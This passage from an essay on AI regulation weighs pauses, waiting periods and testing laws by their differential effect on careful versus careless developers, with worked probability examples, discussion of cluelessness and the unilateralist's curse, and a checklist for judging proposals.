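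Leicht also doubted that radical proposals would help moderate ones. Democratic moderates had attacked the data-centre bill within hours, calling it "idiocy" and "China First", and he saw nobody offering a gentler version. By December, three bills would have let the government block dangerous models, and none of them would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The radical bills may have had little to do with it, because the break-in at Hugging Face, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essays all came in between, and any of them could explain it better.

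Supporters of a pause have a stronger reply, based on estimates of how much China depends on American progress. If American companies stopped completely and Chinese companies kept up their present pace using only their own resources, the Chinese companies would take a little over a year to catch up. Even a badly designed pause of a few months would leave the United States ahead. Leicht's objection is much more serious for a pause with no end date, which most of the advocates he is answering want.

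Leicht's point about jurisdiction should worry even people who believe that no present project is safe, and to whom it may not matter much who leads after that year. American voters and officials can regulate companies in California, but if frontier development moved to a country that ignored them, they could not stop it a second time.

Leicht's own plan starts with transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, then adds a closely supervised market for outside auditors, and then uses their findings to design narrow interventions. He hopes to do this within months to years. Some of it has begun. METR and Apollo have started work inside the companies, and the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. A waiting period for new models is about as narrow as any intervention yet proposed, so Leicht and Amodei disagree mostly about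 timing. Leicht's plan depends on the auditors finding problems while there is still time to pass a law about them.

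## Whether to avoid interventions whose differential effect is unclear

Leicht would rather begin with transparency and auditors, whose effects are fairly predictable, than with a pause that might move frontier development abroad. Many other proposals also have effects that are hard to predict. Estimates of how much a proposal would slow safe work (x) and unsafe work (y) are always rough, and often nobody can say which is larger. One possible response is to avoid such proposals.

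This principle has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, nobody should adopt an intervention unless its differential effect clearly favours safe work. In the weak form, anyone choosing between interventions should prefer the one whose effect more clearly favours safe work. Both forms are reconstructed from people's arguments. Yudkowsky came close to the strong form in 2001, but he thought regulation was clearly bad. Kaushal and Nolan fit the strong form better, because they only suspected that regulation would backfire and still preferred public funding.

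The case for the principle has four premises:

1. The sign of the differential effect decides whether an intervention helps.
2. Mistakes are hard to undo.
3. Clearer options exist, such as selective support.
4. When many people can each act on their own judgement, harmful interventions happen too often.

The strong form also needs doing nothing to be a neutral default.

### A break-even case

The first premise is false if the time a restriction gains can make up for the position careful projects lose. In the simple race, the rule that slows careful projects by 30% and careless ones by 10% has a clearly bad differential effect, because it cuts the chance that a careful project finishes first from 50% to 43.75%. But it also adds 1.25 years to the average wait.

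The case against the rule is strongest if a careless developer's success is always a disaster. Things then go well only if a careful developer finishes first and its system is safe. Without the rule, a careful developer has a 50% chance of finishing first. If its system has a 60% chance of being safe, the chance of a good outcome is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. With the rule, its chance of finishing first is 43.75%, so the chance that its system is safe would have to rise by one seventh, to 0.3/0.4375, or 68.6%, for a good outcome to be as likely as before.

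Whether 1.25 years could produce such a rise depends on the starting point. The last column of the table shows the fraction by which safety research would have to cut the careful developer's chance of failure each year to produce it, assuming that fraction stays constant.

| Careful developer's chance of building a safe system | Chance needed to break even | Yearly cut in the chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
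| 10% | 11.4% | 1.3% |
| 30% | 34.3% | 4.9% |
| 60% | 68.6% | 17.5% |
| 80% | 91.4% | 49% |
| 90% | over 100% | impossible |

Someone who thinks careful developers are very likely to succeed safely should reject this rule, and if they put the chance above 87.5%, no amount of extra research could make up for the rule's harm. Someone who puts the chance at 10% should accept the rule if safety research makes almost any progress, even though the rule favours less careful developers. So the more people trust today's careful developers, the more reason they have to worry about differential effects.

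The requirement is also smaller if careless developers sometimes succeed safely. The careful developer's chance of safe success then has to rise by a seventh of the gap between the two groups' chances. If careful developers have a 60% chance and careless ones 30%, the break-even figure is 64.3%. If the careless ones have 50%, it is 61.4%.

A stricter rule makes careful projects less likely to finish first but gives them more time. The ban in the earlier example, which stopped 80% of careful work and 40% of careless work, cut their chance of finishing first from 50% to 25% and added 7.5 years. To offset the lower chance of finishing first, their chance of building a safe system would have to double, which is impossible if it is already above 50%. If it is 10%, reducing their chance of failure by about 1.6% a year would be enough, which is only slightly more than the milder rule requires.

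These figures assume that safety research continues at full speed. Without the 30% rule, careful developers do an average of five years of safety work before the first success. If the rule slows their safety research by 30% along with everything else, they do 6.25 × 0.7, or about 4.4 years' worth. They are then less likely to finish first and less likely to be safe if they do. The rule increases the amount of safety work only if safety research keeps more than 80% of its normal speed.

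### When nobody knows the sign

Suppose a rule is equally likely to slow careful projects by 30% and careless ones by 10%, or the other way round, and nobody can tell which. The careful projects' chance of finishing first becomes either 43.75% or 56.25%, and the first success comes 1.25 years later in both cases. Their average chance is still 50%, so the rule is worth having if the careful developers use the extra time to become even slightly safer. Under the strong form, a government would still have to reject it.

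Risk aversion is also no reason to reject an intervention whose differential effect is unclear, because a 50/50 gamble between a 43.75% chance and a 56.25% chance of an outcome is equivalent to a 50% chance of it.

The rule has more to make up for if the evidence suggests that it slows careful projects more. If the probability of this is 70%, their average chance is 47.5%, and a careful developer who starts at 60% must reach 63.2%. That is still much easier than reaching the 68.6% required when the rule is certain to slow careful projects more.

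But it is hard to say where the 50% or the 70% would come from. The philosopher Hilary Greaves examined this kind of problem in her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*, which asks whether effects that nobody can foresee should count in a decision. Helping someone across a road delays a few drivers, which may change when they conceive children and therefore which children are born. One of the descendants might be a tyrant. Greaves argued that such possibilities cancel out and so can't guide the decision, because there is no reason to expect worse effects from helping than from not helping.

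Sometimes there are real reasons to expect an intervention's distant effects to be good, other real reasons to expect them to be bad, and no obvious way to weigh the two. Greaves called this complex cluelessness. With AI restrictions, for example, uneven compliance and leakage could make a rule favour careless developers, but the rule could also slow those developers if they copy the leaders. We can't assume these reasons cancel out just because they point in opposite directions.

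A person in this position may reasonably hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Say the range for the rule slowing careful projects more runs from 30% to 70%, so their average chance of finishing first lies between 47.5% and 52.5%. The verdict then depends on what the extra time does for a careful developer that starts with a 60% chance of building a safe system:

- If its chance rises to 65%, the rule helps at every probability in the range.
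- If it falls to 56%, because the rule has disrupted safety research, the rule does harm at every probability in the range.
- If it rises only to 61%, the rule helps at some probabilities and does harm at others.

Cluelessness prevents an answer only in the last case. Even then it doesn't support the strong form of the rule, because the reasons for rejecting the rule are exactly as unclear as the reasons for adopting it.

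### What doing nothing does

Doing nothing has a differential effect of zero by definition, but the world without an intervention may already favour careless developers.

Suppose careful developers run safety tests that slow them by a third, and equally able but careless developers skip the tests. The careful developers then have a 40% chance of finishing first. A law requiring everyone to run the same tests adds only paperwork for careful developers. If the law reaches just 40% of the careless work, their chance rises to 43.5%, whereas a legislature that waits for perfect enforcement leaves it at 40%. Poor enforcement makes this law less useful but can't make it favor careless developers, because it requires only what careful developers already do.

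The strong form would also preserve whatever rules existed when people started following it, good or bad. For example, US controls on AI chips slow Chinese developers now but may speed up China's own chip industry, so their long-run effect is unclear. A government that followed the strong form would never have adopted these controls, but it could not repeal them now either, because repeal also has an unclear effect.

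### Mistakes that are hard to undo

Barnett's examples of temporary bans that became permanent give the second premise some support, and a regulator created to prevent accidents has little reason to recommend its own abolition. Laws also become outdated. In a short story in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, 1a3orn imagines a regulator that refuses to approve a model because it has become slightly worse at recognising faces with tattoos or piercings. A safety researcher is much more worried about the model's new abilities and wants to investigate them, but her manager orders her to work on the faces or lose her job. Congress passed the rules before anyone had invented the technique that worries her, and nobody has updated them.

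Repealing a bad rule would end that waste, but a developer that had lost six weeks of its lead to the rule would not regain them unless its rivals also lost time.

However, some of the mistakes that restrictions are meant to prevent are much harder to undo. Nobody can recall published model weights, and a catastrophe that kills everyone is permanent. If permanence is a reason for caution, it counts against a reckless training run more than against a law that expires after a year. The second premise instead supports expiry dates and regular reviews, such as the annual review of thresholds that Anthropic proposed.

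It also supports small trials. Suppose a national rule is equally likely to raise the chance of a good outcome by two percentage points or to lower it by two. Adopting the rule without knowing which leaves the chance unchanged on average. If a trial lowers the chance by 0.2 points but shows whether the rule helps, the government can adopt the rule only when it does, for an average gain of 0.5 × 2 − 0.2, or 0.8 points. Taken literally, the strong form would also forbid the trial, because nobody knows the trial's effect in advance.

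Real trials would reveal less than this. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is a sort of trial, and it can show how much the wait slows Anthropic, but because it is voluntary, it can't show whether careless developers would obey a law. A trial in one US state might show whether companies move to another state but not whether they would leave the country. Trials also take time, which is a drawback while AI is improving quickly.

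### Whether clearer options exist

Selective support is the usual example of an intervention with a clear differential effect, but it can also speed up AI in general, as the subsidy did in the simple race.

An intervention's effect can seem clear until other people examine it, as happened in a 2012 discussion on LessWrong. The introduction to the series *AI Risk and Opportunity* asked which kinds of differential technological development to encourage. One commenter wanted to steer AI projects towards "oracle" AI, a system that only answers questions, because people could experiment with it more safely, and saw no drawback to turning an unfriendly AI project into an oracle project. Others soon objected that once knowledge of how to build oracles spread, somebody would modify one to act on its own initiative, and that safety guidelines for oracles might make it harder to argue against building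 general AI at all. The first objection has held up well, because companies have since turned chatbots that mostly answered questions into agents that carry out tasks.

Even where a clearer option exists, its effect may be small. Suppose a grant programme is certain to raise the chance of a good outcome by 0.1 percentage points, while a testing law has a 60% chance of raising it by three points and a 40% chance of lowering it by three. The law would raise the chance by 0.6 points on average, six times as much as the grants. Under the weak form, a government would choose the grants. Doing both would usually be better, because they don't compete for much except political attention.

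The weak form of this rule is sensible as a tie-breaker. If two measures look about equally good on average, the one with the clearer effect is easier to defend, and people are less likely to have exaggerated its benefits. But always putting clarity ahead of the size of the effect can mean rejecting measures with larger expected benefits.

### The unilateralist's curse

The best argument for caution comes from Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They consider a group of people who all want only what is best for everyone, and any one of whom can take some step without the others' consent. Each person estimates the value of the step with some random error. If the step is harmful, it still happens whenever a single person overestimates its value badly enough. The outcome therefore depends on the highest estimate in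 the group, which tends to be too high.

Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England, believing they would do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Let V be the step's true value, which is negative here, and let F(−V) be the probability that one person's error is too small to make the step look good. With N people judging independently, the probability that somebody takes the step is

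1 − F(−V)^N.

If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, F(−V) is about 0.84, so one person alone takes the harmful step 16% of the time. The probability that at least one person takes it is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each act without the others' agreement should hold back enough that the group as a whole acts neither too often nor too rarely. They can pool their evidence, or each can ask what the action would be worth if everyone else had judged it more harshly. In one example, the action's value is as likely to be positive as negative before anyone looks, and each person's estimate is as uncertain as the value itself. If only one person can act, they should do so when their estimate is above 0. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two people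 and 1 with four.

This supports caution, but it falls well short of supporting the strong form. Judging by that evidence alone, someone whose estimate is exactly 1 would be about 76% sure that the step is good. Even with four possible actors, the argument supports requiring moderate confidence, not a clear sign for the effect.

It also applies only to steps that one actor can take alone, such as a state law, a company's decision to publish a method, or an airstrike on another country's data centre. Most restrictions need several parties to agree. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when any one party can block a good step, as with vetoes in the UN Security Council, the mathematics is the same with the sign reversed. A US federal law normally needs the House, the Senate and the president. If each independently judges a law worth +1 with the same errors as before, at least one of them wrongly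 blocks it 40% of the time. For a treaty that needs five essential countries, the figure is 58%. These percentages are only illustrative, because real errors aren't independent and politicians want things other than the common good. But they suggest that countries will pass too few good AI laws and treaties rather than too many bad ones.

A developer, on the other hand, can train a dangerous model alone. If a dozen developers could each start a training run whose true value is −1, there is an 87% chance that at least one would, even if all of them cared only about the common good. Commercial motives make this even more likely. So the unilateralist's curse is a better argument for restricting developers than for leaving them alone, as long as there is broad agreement on the restriction.

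### Grace's claim about too little regulation

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, rejects the caution behind the principle. She has the impression that people around her consider it sophisticated to worry about over-regulating AI and about getting the rules exactly right. She replies that "the stakes of overregulation are minuscule compared to the stakes of underregulating here". She groups badly designed rules with excessive ones because she thinks they will very often just slow AI unintentionally. She also sees little risk that people would stop AI development and then fail to restart it for an extremely long time, and she compares this worry to being on fire and refusing help for fear of never getting warm again.

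For mild rules, the race model mostly supports her. In the earlier case, where a careful developer's AI had a 20% risk of catastrophe and a careless one's had 50%, the rule that favored the careless developer raised the overall risk only from 35% to about 36.9%, even if nobody used the extra time. A measure that stopped dangerous AI would remove up to 35 points of risk, so a mistake that adds 1.9 points is small by comparison.

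The best reply is that a badly designed rule can do something worse than slow AI, as 1a3orn's 2023 stories illustrate. In one, the United States shuts down its AI companies after a film frightens the public. Researchers move abroad, some to India and Australia, and within one to four years AI is back where it was, now in the countries least concerned about safety. The safety work done in the meantime is nearly useless because the systems available for study were too weak. In another, a regulator refuses computing power to a team that wants to study how models work, but approves large requests from the biggest AI companies and defence contractors because the forms suit them. 1a3orn compares this to a US environmental law that, as officials enforce it, exempts some oil and gas projects while still applying to many similar renewable ones.

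1a3orn expects more than one of these patterns to appear if heavy regulation passes. In the 20% and 50% case, the leaky ban from the break-even examples raises the overall risk from 35% to 42.5%, which isn't a minuscule increase. To cancel it, both groups would have to become safer by one percentage point for each of the 7.5 extra years. That wouldn't happen if 1a3orn is right that the extra years would be wasted.

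The disagreement is largely about whether researchers could use a delay well. 1a3orn's story is too pessimistic about this, since researchers have learned important things from older models. Grace's claim that misregulation mostly just slows AI development further is the weakest part of her argument, because a rule can also change who does the work. She is probably right about measures that slow most developers to a similar degree, but the reply to her is stronger for a strict rule that half the world ignores.

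Other people object to regulation for reasons unrelated to the risk of catastrophe. Reece (2026), a blogger who wasn't sure he agreed, quoted a writer in the technology newsletter Stratechery who would rather accept the risk than a national or global regulatory regime on intelligence: "Surviving isn't everything; living freely counts for an awful lot as well." For someone with these values, over-regulation does great harm even if it makes everyone safer. This is a serious objection to a worldwide ban that lasts for decades, but a much weaker one to a testing requirement for a dozen large companies.

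### How to judge a proposal

The strong form of the principle would rule out many useful measures. But it still matters whether a measure slows safe projects more than unsafe ones, and anyone judging a proposal should try to estimate this. The following steps use a federal law with a 90-day waiting period as an example.

1. Decide which kinds of work to compare, and find out what each group does already. Here the groups are careful and careless developers. Anthropic already waits 14 days, and the law would extend the wait and apply it to others.
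2. Estimate how much the proposal slows each group, including the share of work it really reaches and any work that moves elsewhere. If a new model makes research 1.2 times as fast, a 90-day wait costs 15 days. If models come out every 180 days, developers who obey work about 7.7% slower. Suppose the law reaches all careful work but only half of careless work, which then slows by about 3.8%.
3. Turn the slowdowns into lost position and gained time. In an even race, the careful developers' chance of finishing first falls from 50% to 49%, and the average wait grows from 5 years to 5.3.
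4. Check what happens to safety research. The waiting period exempts it, so the extra time is useful. If the law slowed safety research as much as everything else, the answer would probably be no.
5. Compare the likely gain in safety with the break-even figure, using the estimates of people who disagree. If a careless success is always a disaster, a careful developer with a 60% chance of building a safe system must reach about 61.3%. One with a 10% chance must reach only 10.2%. One with a 95% chance must reach 97%, which means removing about 40% of its remaining risk in less than four months. A pessimist should support the law, and a strong optimist should oppose it.
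6. If the answer changes with one uncertain number, redesign the proposal to improve that number, or run a trial with an end date that measures it. For the waiting period, the number to improve is the share of careless work the law reaches. Evaluators inside the companies could both measure it and raise it.
7. Count how many others could take the same step alone, and how many could block it. A state legislature that acts alone should want a wider margin than the estimates alone suggest. A member of Congress who thinks the law is slightly better than nothing has less reason to hold back, because the other chamber and the president can still stop it.
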